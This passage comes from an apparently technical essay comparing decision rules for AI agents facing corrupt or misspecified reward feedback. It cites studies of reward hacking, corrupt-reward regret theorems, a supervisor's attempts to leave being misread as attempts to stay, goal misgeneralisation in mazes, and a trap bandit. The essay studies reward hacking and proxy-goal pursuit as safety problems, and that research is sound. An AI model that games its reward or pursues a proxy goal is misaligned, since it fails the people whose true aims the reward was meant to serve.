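| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

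The true rewards are averages in each environment's own units. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy, and they leave out behaviour that the reference policy never showed. Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, but ORPO earned more true reward in Traffic, Tomato and the language model. In Pandemic, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, so it failed to prevent reward hacking there.

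Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in Traffic and Pandemic. Across most of these correlations, Max-Min had the highest average reward and the least variation.

Some of the worst-case advantage came from estimating L more accurately rather than from the new objective. Both methods estimate L with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and the original ORPO trained this network only briefly. When Liu and colleagues trained it fully, ORPO's worst case improved in all four environments where they tried this, and in Tomato it reached −1.09, better than Max-Min's −1.37.

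The worst-case figures also show that the training did not follow the maxmin rule exactly. On this scale the reference policy's worst case is 0, because its average true reward is 0 under every function in the set. All the trained policies in the table have worst cases below 0, so an agent that applied the rule exactly would have preferred the reference policy to any of them. Yet Max-Min beat the reference policy on true reward in all five environments. The assumed correlation evidently allowed reward functions much worse than the real ones.

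### When every model may be wrong

A maxmin agent assumes that its set contains the correct distribution. Formenti distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that this assumption can blur. Under risk, the agent has one probability distribution and doesn't know which outcome it will get. Under ambiguity, it has several distributions and doesn't know which is correct. Under misspecification, the correct distribution may not be among them.

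Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule that treats ambiguity and misspecification separately. The agent starts with a set of structured models, which somebody has scientific or practical reasons to propose, such as the competing models of the climate. It also considers unstructured models, which are probability distributions with no such support. An unstructured model counts for less the further it lies from the structured ones. In its most tractable form, the rule gives each action the value

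min over p of { expected value under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest structured model }

The minimum is over all probability distributions. The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. λ sets how heavily the rule penalizes distance from the structured models, so a low λ represents a strong fear that all of them are wrong. If λ is infinite, the rule excludes unstructured models and becomes maxmin expected utility.

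In the payoff table, the engineer's structured models are the corruption probabilities from 5 to 60 percent, and the unstructured models are all other probabilities.

| λ | Follow the feedback | Hedge | Default | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4 | Hedge |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4 | Hedge |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4 | Default |

When λ is 5, the minimum for hedging occurs at a 77 percent chance of corruption, well outside the engineer's range. The agent still considers that possibility but gives it reduced weight. An agent whose range extended to 77 percent would give it full weight and take the default.

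Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the general form of their rule from axioms about two rankings. The first ranks one act above another only if it is better under every structured model, after allowing for each model's possible errors. The second determines the agent's choices and must preserve every comparison in the first. If the first ranking doesn't place an uncertain act above a certain result, the agent chooses the certain result.

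They also show that an agent that fears misspecification in this sense can't satisfy certainty-independence. When λ is 2, the agent values the default at 4 and hedging at 3.8, so it prefers the default. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether the agent receives the payoff from its action or a fixed payment of 4. The default is still worth 4, but hedging is now worth about 4.1, so the preference reverses. Halving the stakes reduces the harm from a wrong model but not the penalty for departing from the structured models. The agent is therefore bolder when less is at stake, which seems sensible but violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

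An agent may also put weights on its models and distrust the weights. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies a version of the rule with one penalty for doubting each model and another for doubting the weights. An investor, for example, might have two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree on how likely a boom is. Her doubts about the forecasts matter whether she bets on a normal year or a boom, but her doubts about the weights matter only if she bets on a boom. Hashidate proves that the two penalties reduce to a single penalty around the weighted average of the models exactly when they are equal. If they differ, the investor's caution depends on the bet, so no single number describes it.

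### Where the edges of the set come from

Critics of sets of priors object that a range is as arbitrary as a single number. An engineer who can't defend 30 percent may have equal trouble defending a limit of 60 percent, yet a maxmin agent counts a prior just inside that limit fully and ignores one just outside it. The axioms don't help justify the limit, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from the agent's preferences without connecting it to any information the agent has, as Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues point out.

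One reply is that the exact edges of the range seldom matter, but this gives sets no advantage, because a Bayesian's single probability has the same tolerance. In the payoff table, a maxmin agent hedges whether the top of its range is 51 or 74 percent, and the same thresholds apply to the Bayesian's probability.

Liu and colleagues' experiments show that the edges of the set can matter a great deal. Their set depends on r, and in Traffic they trained Max-Min with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9. It earned more true reward than the reference policy at 0.3 and 0.4, and less at the other seven values. In Pandemic it beat the reference policy only at 0.7 and above. For the main comparison, they chose the r that gave the best worst-case return in each environment. This doesn't require access to the true reward, but r is supposed to describe how well the proxy tracks the true reward, and a good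 worst-case return is no evidence that the chosen r is accurate.

A better reply is that evidence can set the bounds. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of actions whose true reward somebody has measured. If 100 independent measurements gave a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. With 1,000 measurements, it would run from about 0.45 to 0.55. A cautious designer could use the lower end of the interval. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising the largest regret over all values of r when there are no such measurements, but they leave this for future work.

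Knowledge about the form of the reward can also shrink the set. In a second version of Max-Min, Liu and colleagues allow only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the gap between vehicles. True reward rose from −750 to −675 in Traffic and from −11.0 to −9.9 in Pandemic. The narrower set gives less protection if the designers have the wrong list of features. When Liu and colleagues measured the worst case with the true reward's features instead of the proxy's, this version's result in Traffic fell from 0.20 to −0.12, below the −0.06 of ordinary Max-Min. A designer can't avoid this risk simply by making the set as wide as possible, because an analysis that allows too many kinds of error may give little useful guidance on the decision, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*.

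Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, build the set from a Bayesian model instead of asking someone to specify the set directly. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the possible chances of corruption. This distribution and a separate setting for the agent's attitude to ambiguity together determine the set. In one simple case, the agent keeps every prior it could reach by concentrating on some third of its distribution.

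This answers the complaint that, when the agent must act at once, the Bayesian rule treats an estimate based on a thousand audits the same as one based on ignorance. An agent that knows nothing might treat all chances of corruption as equally likely. The lowest third of them averages 17 percent and the highest third 83 percent, so its set runs between those two averages, and it takes the default. An agent with a Beta(500, 500) prior gets a set from roughly 48 to 52 percent, and it hedges.

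The choice of a third is still a judgement about how cautious the agent should be, but the designers can debate it separately from the evidence. It also matters less as evidence accumulates. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the set shrinks to a single prior as the underlying distribution concentrates on one value. For an agent with doubtful feedback, this shrinking requires audits or some other outside check, since ratings that fit an honest source and a corrupt one equally well do not narrow the set.

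## What happens when the agent's assumptions are wrong

All four rules require someone to specify which kinds of corruption are possible. Without that assumption, an agent can't do well under any of them.

### When any corruption is possible

If corruption can turn any true reward into any observed one, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each world with one in which the agent observes the same rewards but each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r.

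Take any policy and let G be the true reward it collects over t steps in the original world. Its rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it collects t − G in the mirror world. Now let M be the most and m the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror world is t − m. The regrets are therefore

regret in the original world = M − G

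regret in the mirror world = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

For any policy, the regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing the original world where this gap is widest completes the proof.

For example, a house robot has 100 steps to divide between the shower and the kitchen. Each step in one room earns 1, and each step in the other earns nothing. If the robot ignores its sensor and spends 50 steps in each room, its regret is 50 in both possible worlds, half the maximum. With ten rooms, only one of which has any reward, the robot can't guarantee a regret that low. If the sensor shows the same reward everywhere, the robot collects a tenth of the available reward on average across the ten possible worlds, so its regret is 90 or more in at least one of them.

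The theorem applies to all four rules because it doesn't depend on how the agent chose its policy. But a Bayesian agent can avoid high average regret by giving a tiny probability to the mirror image of an honest world, where the sensor shows 1 in worthless rooms and 0 in the best ones. The agent's worst-case regret is still high. An agent using minimax regret has to consider its regret in the mirror world, however unlikely that world is, unless somebody removes it from the list of possible worlds.

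### A few corrupt states

In a second theorem, Everitt and colleagues make the agent's task much easier by adding the assumptions behind their quantilisation bound, including that at most q states are corrupt. The agent maximises expected true reward under a prior that gives some weight to every possible world. Yet whenever q is at least 2, there are problems of this kind in which both this agent and an ordinary reinforcement learner have a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt.

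The construction uses six rooms, each one step from every other. The possible rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two rooms are corrupt. The agent visits every room and sees the rewards in the first row of the table.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Room 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if no room is corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
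| True reward if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

If the agent thinks corruption is unlikely, it goes to room 6 and stays there. If rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, it loses 5/6 of a unit at every step. It never discovers the corruption, because room 6 always shows the same reward. With 100 rooms, the loss would be 0.99 per step.

A different prior wouldn't protect the agent. Whichever room it prefers after seeing them all, there is a possible world where that room is worth 1/6 and another is worth 1. The proof requires only that the agent strictly prefer some room, and Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors lead to such a preference, though some very even ones may not.

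This result is less damaging to Bayesian expected value than it looks, because a Bayesian doesn't aim to limit worst-case regret. Suppose the agent considers only the two worlds in the table and gives the corrupt one a 2 percent probability.

| Behaviour after exploring | Regret per step if no room is corrupt | Regret per step if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt | Expected regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
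| Stay in room 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.017 |
| Alternate between rooms 5 and 6 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.092 |

Alternating has a lower worst-case regret than staying in room 6, but more than five times the expected regret. If the 2 percent figure is well founded, the Bayesian is right to stay.

The proof requires only that the agent settle on one room because of the rewards it has observed. It doesn't use Bayes' rule, so a maxmin or minimax-regret agent that had to settle on one room would fail in the same way. An agent can avoid this by randomising. With two corrupt rooms among 100, quantilisation limits long-run regret to about 0.26 per step. An agent could also avoid it without randomness, by rotating on a fixed timetable among several rooms with high observed rewards.

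The theorem counts against committing to one option that nobody can check. It also counts against Bayesian expected value, to the extent that the rule gives an agent no reason to spread its choices across options unless it is exactly indifferent between them. The theorem refutes the idea that treating reward as evidence rather than as its goal is enough to make an agent safe. More thinking about the same observations won't help such an agent, but decoupled feedback can, because it lets the agent check a room's reward from elsewhere.

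### The misread supervisor

The agent that mistakes a person's attempts to leave for attempts to stay has the same problem. In Everitt and colleagues' full example, it shares two rooms with its supervisor. The agent can go to either room, or it can wait and let the supervisor's action influence where they go next. Whenever the agent waits in room 2, it sees the supervisor try to stay there, but half the time they end up in room 1.

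One explanation for what the agent observes is that the supervisor prefers room 2 but succeeds in staying only half the time. The other is that the supervisor prefers room 1 and keeps trying to leave, which works half the time. In that case, a fault in room 2 makes each attempt to leave look like an attempt to stay. Since both explanations predict the same observations, an agent that starts 90 percent sure that it sees correctly is still 90 percent sure after a thousand observations. It therefore chooses room 2 permanently, which is the worst choice if the supervisor wanted to leave. Watching from room 1 doesn't help, because the supervisor can't affect where they go from there.

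An agent using minimax regret could divide its time equally between the rooms. If the preferred room is worth 1 and the other nothing, the agent loses half a unit per step on average under either explanation. This limits the loss, but the agent still doesn't learn what the supervisor wants. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose ways for a learner to infer when an expert is ineffective or compromised, but their learner also sees the rewards from its own actions, which it can use for comparison. Everitt and colleagues needed a more elaborate construction here than for the robot in the shower, so they suggest that agents that learn by watching may be less vulnerable.

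### What an error in the prior costs

These examples show how badly an agent can do in a single world. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies how much an agent loses on average if its prior is slightly wrong. The paper assumes that there is a true prior, a distribution from which the agent's world is drawn. For example, if the agent's sensor comes from a factory that makes thousands of them, the share that are faulty determines the true prior.

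Their main result concerns Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian shortcut. At each step, the agent draws one possible world at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that world. Let H be the number of steps, B the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions, and ε the total variation distance between the agent's prior and the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Compared with an agent that uses the true prior,

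average reward lost ≤ 2 × H² × ε × B

Suppose 5 percent of sensors are faulty but the agent assumes 4 percent, and its prior is otherwise correct, so ε is 0.01. If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, the agent loses at most 2 units of reward over ten steps. Over fifty steps the bound is 50 units, the maximum possible reward, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The number of steps enters the bound twice. Data can push two posteriors further apart than the priors were, but on average they differ by at most 2ε. At each step, the agent therefore has at most a 2ε chance of choosing differently because of its error, and over H steps the chance of at least one such choice is at most 2Hε. After such a choice, its record differs from the one it would have had with the true prior, and it could lose up to B at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues construct cases with many actions in which the loss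 is about H²ε/2 when B is 1, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a factor of about four.

An agent that worked out the best plan for all H steps, as Bayesian expected value strictly requires, would have a better guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the prior by ε changes the average value of any fixed plan by at most εH. The agent may overrate its own plan by that amount and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so it loses at most 2εH, or 0.2 units over ten steps in the sensor example. But such planning is usually far too slow. Some other methods that use a prior are also very sensitive to small errors in it. Simchowitz and colleagues mention one that always takes a particular action if the prior gives that action any chance of being best, so an arbitrarily small change in the prior can change everything the method does.

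An agent that faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior from experience. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per task, agents that did this soon overtook one with a fixed, wrong prior. Halving the error in the estimate takes about four times as many tasks. But the agent estimates the prior from observed rewards, so corrupt feedback would make the estimated prior wrong as well.

All of these bounds are averages over the worlds that the true prior produces. An engineer with a single boat may care only about the world that boat is in. We can represent this with a true prior that gives that world probability 1, but if the agent gave it a probability of 0.02, as the agent in room 6 did, then ε is 0.98 and the bound is useless.

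Over long periods, an agent can recover from a poor prior as long as the prior gives the truth some weight and the data can reveal it. Recent work on Thompson sampling suggests that the agent can recover without losing much reward. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) shows that a very wide prior makes an agent explore more at the start but doesn't affect how fast it loses reward later. In simulated games, *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) varied the mean and spread of the prior and found almost no difference in long-run regret. However, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the usual guarantees assume wide priors. If the prior gives too little probability to the best action being best, the agent may try it too rarely and keep losing reward indefinitely.

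### When no hypothesis is true

A prior can also leave the truth out completely. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to the posterior in that case. In the modern statement of his theorem, which *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

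D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and Q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence measures how much worse predictions made with Q are, per observation, than predictions made with P.

Suppose a boat learns what its lagoon loop is worth from viewers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. It assumes that 90 percent of viewers approve if the loop is valuable and 30 percent approve if it is worthless. The loop is in fact worthless, but 70 percent approve because it looks exciting. The divergence from the true approval rate is about 0.15 for "valuable" and 0.34 for "worthless", so each mark raises the natural log odds of "valuable" by about 0.19 on average. After 100 marks, 70 of them thumbs up, the odds have shifted towards "valuable" by a factor of about 100 million. A boat that started at a thousand to one against the loop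 being valuable would end at about 100,000 to one in favour.

The hypothesis the boat now believes fits the data badly. If 90 percent of viewers really approved, the chance of 70 or fewer thumbs up in 100 would be less than one in a million. A person might notice this and suspect that both hypotheses were wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the two with each other, and "worthless" fits even worse.

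Suppose the boat's prior had also given the true hypothesis, "worthless, but 70 percent approve", a probability of just one in a million, with the rest split about equally between the other two hypotheses. After the same 100 marks, the true hypothesis would be about nine times as probable as "valuable". But the prior should probably also include "valuable, and 70 percent approve", which fits the marks exactly as well. No number of marks can change the odds between these two hypotheses, so the boat's choice would depend on their prior odds.

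Berk also showed that a posterior may never settle when the model is wrong. Suppose 50 percent of viewers approve, but the boat considers only 30 and 70 percent. The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the odds between them depend only on the difference between the numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. After 10,000 marks, that difference is typically about 100, which makes the odds about 10³⁷ to one. As the majority switches between thumbs up and thumbs down, the boat goes from near certainty in one wrong hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

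A more flexible model solves the problem only if it is close enough to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the analysis to models with infinitely many parameters, and points out that a posterior can't assign any probability outside the original model.

Wrong models can have a large effect on an agent's decisions. With correct models, Thompson sampling's total regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time, as *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) recounts. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), simulated the method with wrong models. The agent shifted its belief from the true parameter to false ones that seemed to fit better, and its average regret stayed constant instead of shrinking.

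In *Priors Matter* (2025), Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan found signs of wrong assumptions in Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action. Researchers usually assume that the errors in these estimates are normally distributed, but tests on standard benchmark tasks often contradicted this. The standard priors also fitted badly, and better ones improved performance. The strongest sign was that agents did better when the posterior was artificially sharpened to understate their uncertainty, which shouldn't happen if the prior and the assumptions about the data are right.

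Designers can look for such problems before they deploy an agent. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper limit on a Bayesian agent's regret from how far its posterior is from the true environment. In a common type of model, this distance is the sum of the error in the agent's average prediction and the spread of its predictions. If the error stays large while the spread is small, the agent is confident but biased. This check would catch the boat that expects 90 percent approval and sees 70. But because it compares predictions with recorded rewards, it would miss a boat that correctly predicts 70 percent approval and wrongly takes it as a sign of value.

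### When the agent's actions shape its data

In Berk's result, the observations don't depend on anyone's actions, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend his result to this case. The agent's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit its data, with each action weighted by how often the agent has taken it. Those beliefs determine what it does next. In some of their examples the agent never settles on one action, and in a few even the share of time it spends on each action keeps changing.

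One cited example is a teacher who doesn't know about regression to the mean. Students who do unusually well tend to do worse the next time, and students who do unusually badly tend to do better, whatever anyone tells them. A teacher who praises the first group and criticises the second sees performance fall after praise and rise after criticism, and so concludes that criticism works. Further experience keeps reinforcing that belief.

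Economists call a stable outcome of this kind a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent's action is best given its belief, and no other hypothesis it considers fits the resulting data better. Formenti contrasts this with a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the belief has to fit the data exactly. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's predictions can keep failing as long as no alternative it considers would do better. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes the same loop in Markov decision processes, where a wrong model leads to a policy that produces data supporting the model.

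An agent can hold a wrong belief forever even when the truth is among its hypotheses. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) studies an agent that believes outcomes follow a straight line, a + bx, where x is its action. The true line is α + βx. If the agent always takes the same action, it can keep believing in the wrong line as long as that line and the true one give the same average outcome for that action. For example, suppose an agent controls a boat whose true average result is 2 + 3x, and it always sets the throttle at x = 1, which gives an average of 5. If it believes the result averages 5 at every setting, its results match what it expects, so it has no reason to try another setting.

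### Mazes that seldom reveal the goal

An agent can also be wrong about which situations it will face. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese is usually somewhere else after deployment, the mouse may run skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, and a maze is revealing if the agent can lose more than some amount C of true reward by pursuing the proxy goal there.

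The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of mazes. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so the theorem applies to policies whose average reward is within a small distance ε of the best. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and revealing mazes make up a share α of training and β of deployment. In all other mazes, any policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. If α is no larger than ε, a policy can be within ε of the best average in training and still pursue the proxy goal everywhere, losing more than βC on average after deployment. The proof uses a mouse that always pursues the proxy goal. In training it loses at most 1 in each revealing maze and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within ε. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more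 than 0.45 after deployment.

The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, where an adversary chooses the mixture of mazes that gives the policy the most regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns an average reward within ε of the best possible after deployment, whatever mixture of the available mazes it meets. This holds because the mouse can see the maze, so one policy could be optimal in every maze and have no regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on any mixture.

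An agent with doubtful feedback doesn't have this advantage. It can't see which column of the payoff table it is in, and even if it randomises, the lowest regret it can guarantee is 2 units. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that can't see everything, but the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that is unavoidable.

The experiments covered both kinds of training in three simulated environments. Revealing mazes made up between 0.001 and 10 percent of the basic training mixture, with additional runs at 0 and 100 percent. The last column of the table shows the approximate share of revealing mazes that ordinary training needed to reliably produce the right goal.

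| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Revealing mazes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third environment, most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The revealing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting extra keys.

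The regret-based methods keep a collection of the mazes with the highest estimated regret and train on those. PLR can only reuse mazes that have already come up in the basic mixture, while ACCEL also makes small changes to mazes and keeps the harder versions. Both need the best possible score in each maze, which the researchers either calculated exactly or estimated as the highest score the agent had achieved there.

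ACCEL with exact scores learned the right goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of revealing mazes, down to 0.001 percent. The other combinations failed when revealing mazes became too rare, though they usually worked at smaller shares than ordinary training did. In the corner environment, all of them succeeded when 1 percent of mazes were revealing.

ACCEL searches for mazes with high regret, so its results depend on how accurately it estimates regret. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys environment. Revealing mazes there have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high score by chance. The highest score so far was therefore well below the best possible one. This made ACCEL underestimate the regret and pass over the mazes it needed.

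Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin, which trains the agent for the best worst-case score, can also produce the wrong goal if some mazes offer little reward to any policy. In an impossible maze, the mouse scores zero whatever it does. That maze is therefore the worst case for every policy, and maximin gives the mouse no reason to look for cheese in the other mazes.

These results support minimax regret when the agent weights situations wrongly, but they don't show how it handles corrupt feedback, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the revealing mazes. They acknowledge that in practice rewards may well be wrong in such unusual cases. If a bug in some mazes awarded points for reaching an empty corner, a mouse that went to the cheese would appear to have high regret, and a regret-based method would train on those mazes more than ordinary training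 would. A defender of expected value could add that averaging is fine if the training mixture matches deployment, but designers often don't know the deployment mixture.

### When the truth lies outside the set

Minimax regret protected the mice only against mazes the method could find. When the basic mixture contained no revealing mazes and ACCEL's changes couldn't create any, mice trained with ACCEL also learned the wrong goal. In a further experiment, ACCEL's changes could turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one, and ACCEL then succeeded without any revealing mazes in the mixture.

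Rules that use sets of priors have similar limits, but a small mistake about the range does limited harm. If the true prior lies outside the set, an action's expected value can fall below its guaranteed minimum by at most d times the spread of its payoffs, where d is the total variation distance between the true prior and the nearest prior in the set. If the engineer puts the chance of corruption between 5 and 60 percent, hedging has a guaranteed expected value of 4.6 units, and its payoffs differ by 4. If the chance is really 80 percent, d is 0.2 and hedging is worth 3.8 units, slightly less than the default's 4. With a range of 5 to 30 percent, the engineer would follow the feedback, expecting at least 7 units, but its true expected value would be 2.

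No such limit applies if nobody listed the true state. Quantilisation also loses its guarantee if the designers allowed for one corrupt state in 1,000 and there are 100. Even the rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues designed for misspecified models can't take account of a state that every structured model rules out, because its penalty for considering that state is infinite.

Collecting more data can make a robust agent as overconfident as a Bayesian. Suppose the boat with the thumbs-up marks uses a set of priors that put the chance that the loop is valuable anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, but none of them includes the possibility that viewers approve of a worthless loop. After updating on the same 100 marks, even the prior that started at 5 percent puts the chance that the loop is valuable above 99.9999 percent. The maxmin agent then has almost no ambiguity left to be cautious about,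 so it circles in the lagoon.

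## What caution costs

Over-conservatism is the value an agent gives up by distrusting feedback it could safely have trusted. In the payoff table, this is 3 units for hedging and 6 for the default, the same as their regrets in the honest column.

An agent can take such a loss and still have chosen well, just as a homeowner can be right to buy insurance in a year without a fire. Compared with following the feedback, hedging loses 3 units if the feedback is honest and gains 3 if it is corrupt. Moving from hedging to the default loses another 3 units if the feedback is honest but gains only 1 more if it is corrupt, so each unit of protection requires risking three times as much as in the first step. Caution can also take more time. Che and colleagues' minimax-regret learner needed far more data than an oracle given the quality of its source.

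### The trap bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit with a trap to compare a worst-case agent with several Bayesian agents. One arm gives a reward of 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know at first which is which. The world may also be safe or risky. In a risky world, the agent should avoid the arm that gives rewards more often, because pulling it sometimes loses 1,000 units.

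The worst-case agent follows infra-Bayesianism, a framework that separates uncertainty an agent can express as probabilities from uncertainty it can't. The agent starts out thinking that the two arms are equally likely to be the better one. But it has no probability for a risky world, so it values each arm by the worse of the two worlds. In effect, it allows for any chance of risk from 0 to 1, whereas each Bayesian has a single prior, either 0.99 or 0.01. The greedy Bayesians always pull the arm with the higher expected value, and the others use Thompson sampling.

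| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior chance of risk | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
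| 1% | Worst-case | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When 99 percent of worlds are risky, the worst-case agent and the greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior do equally well. A greedy Bayesian that assigns a 1 percent probability to a risky world has a median regret more than 60 times theirs.

The regrets also imply the chance, c, of a catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm is worth 0.7 − 1,000c per pull on average and the other 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 1,000c − 0.4 to the regret. The lowest regret in the risky worlds, 9.6, comes from one such pull, so c is about 0.01. The highest, 960, comes from 100 pulls.

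Suppose a greedy Bayesian knows which arm looks better and puts the chance of a risky world at α. The better-looking arm is then worth 0.7 − 10α per pull and the other 0.3, so the agent avoids the better-looking arm once α exceeds 0.04. (An agent that planned all 100 pulls would accept a risk of up to about 6 percent, because it could switch arms after the first catastrophe.)

The results fit this threshold. With a prior of 0.99, the greedy Bayesian had the same regret and catastrophe rate as the worst-case agent. With a prior of 0.01, it seems to have pulled the trapped arm until a catastrophe revealed the danger. If each pull had a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, 63 percent of runs would have one within 100 pulls, close to the observed 65 percent.

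A Bayesian with a prior of 0.1 or 0.5 would also have avoided the trap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against expected value in general, because the Bayesians that failed had estimated the risk at 99 times too low, below the 4 percent threshold. Aryal and colleagues note that expected value already favours the conservative arm when risk is likely. Still, few people could tell from experience whether a rare danger has a probability of 1 percent or 7 percent, and here those two estimates lead to opposite actions.

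When 99 percent of worlds are safe, the worst-case agent pulls the worse arm on about 99 of its 100 turns. The better arm would have earned about 70 units, and the agent gives up 39.6 of them. The greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior has a median loss of 0.4 units. That median doesn't reflect its rare catastrophes, which occurred in 1.5 percent of runs, while the worst-case agent had none. But even if the Bayesian lost 600 units in every risky world, those worlds would add only about 6 units to its average regret.

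Aryal and colleagues also ran a bandit experiment in which the chance of a payoff could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst-case agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 but can earn 0.3 less per pull than the first arm would if the first is at its best and the second at its worst. The Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm.

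### Estimating a proportion

Statistics textbooks use a simpler problem to show the downside of caution. Suppose engineers audit n rooms, find that X of them corrupt the house robot's sensor, and want to estimate θ, the share of all rooms that corrupt it. The obvious estimate is the sample share, X/n. Its average squared error is θ(1 − θ)/n, which is largest, at 1/(4n), when half of all rooms corrupt the sensor.

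Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, derived minimax estimates for several problems under squared error. Mackey, Kumar and Zhang (2015), in *STATS 300A*, derive the one for a proportion by finding a Bayes estimate whose expected loss is the same for every θ. Such an estimate is minimax because any estimate with a smaller maximum expected loss would also have a smaller average loss under the same prior, and no estimate can have a smaller average loss under that prior than the Bayes estimate.

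With a Beta(a, b) prior, the Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(n + a + b), and its average loss is

[nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)²] / (n + a + b)²

The terms in θ² cancel if (a + b)² = n, and the terms in θ cancel if 2a(a + b) = n. Both conditions hold when a = b = √n/2, which gives the minimax estimate

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n)

with an average loss of 1/(4(√n + 1)²) for every θ. The table compares the two estimates, with losses in squared percentage points.

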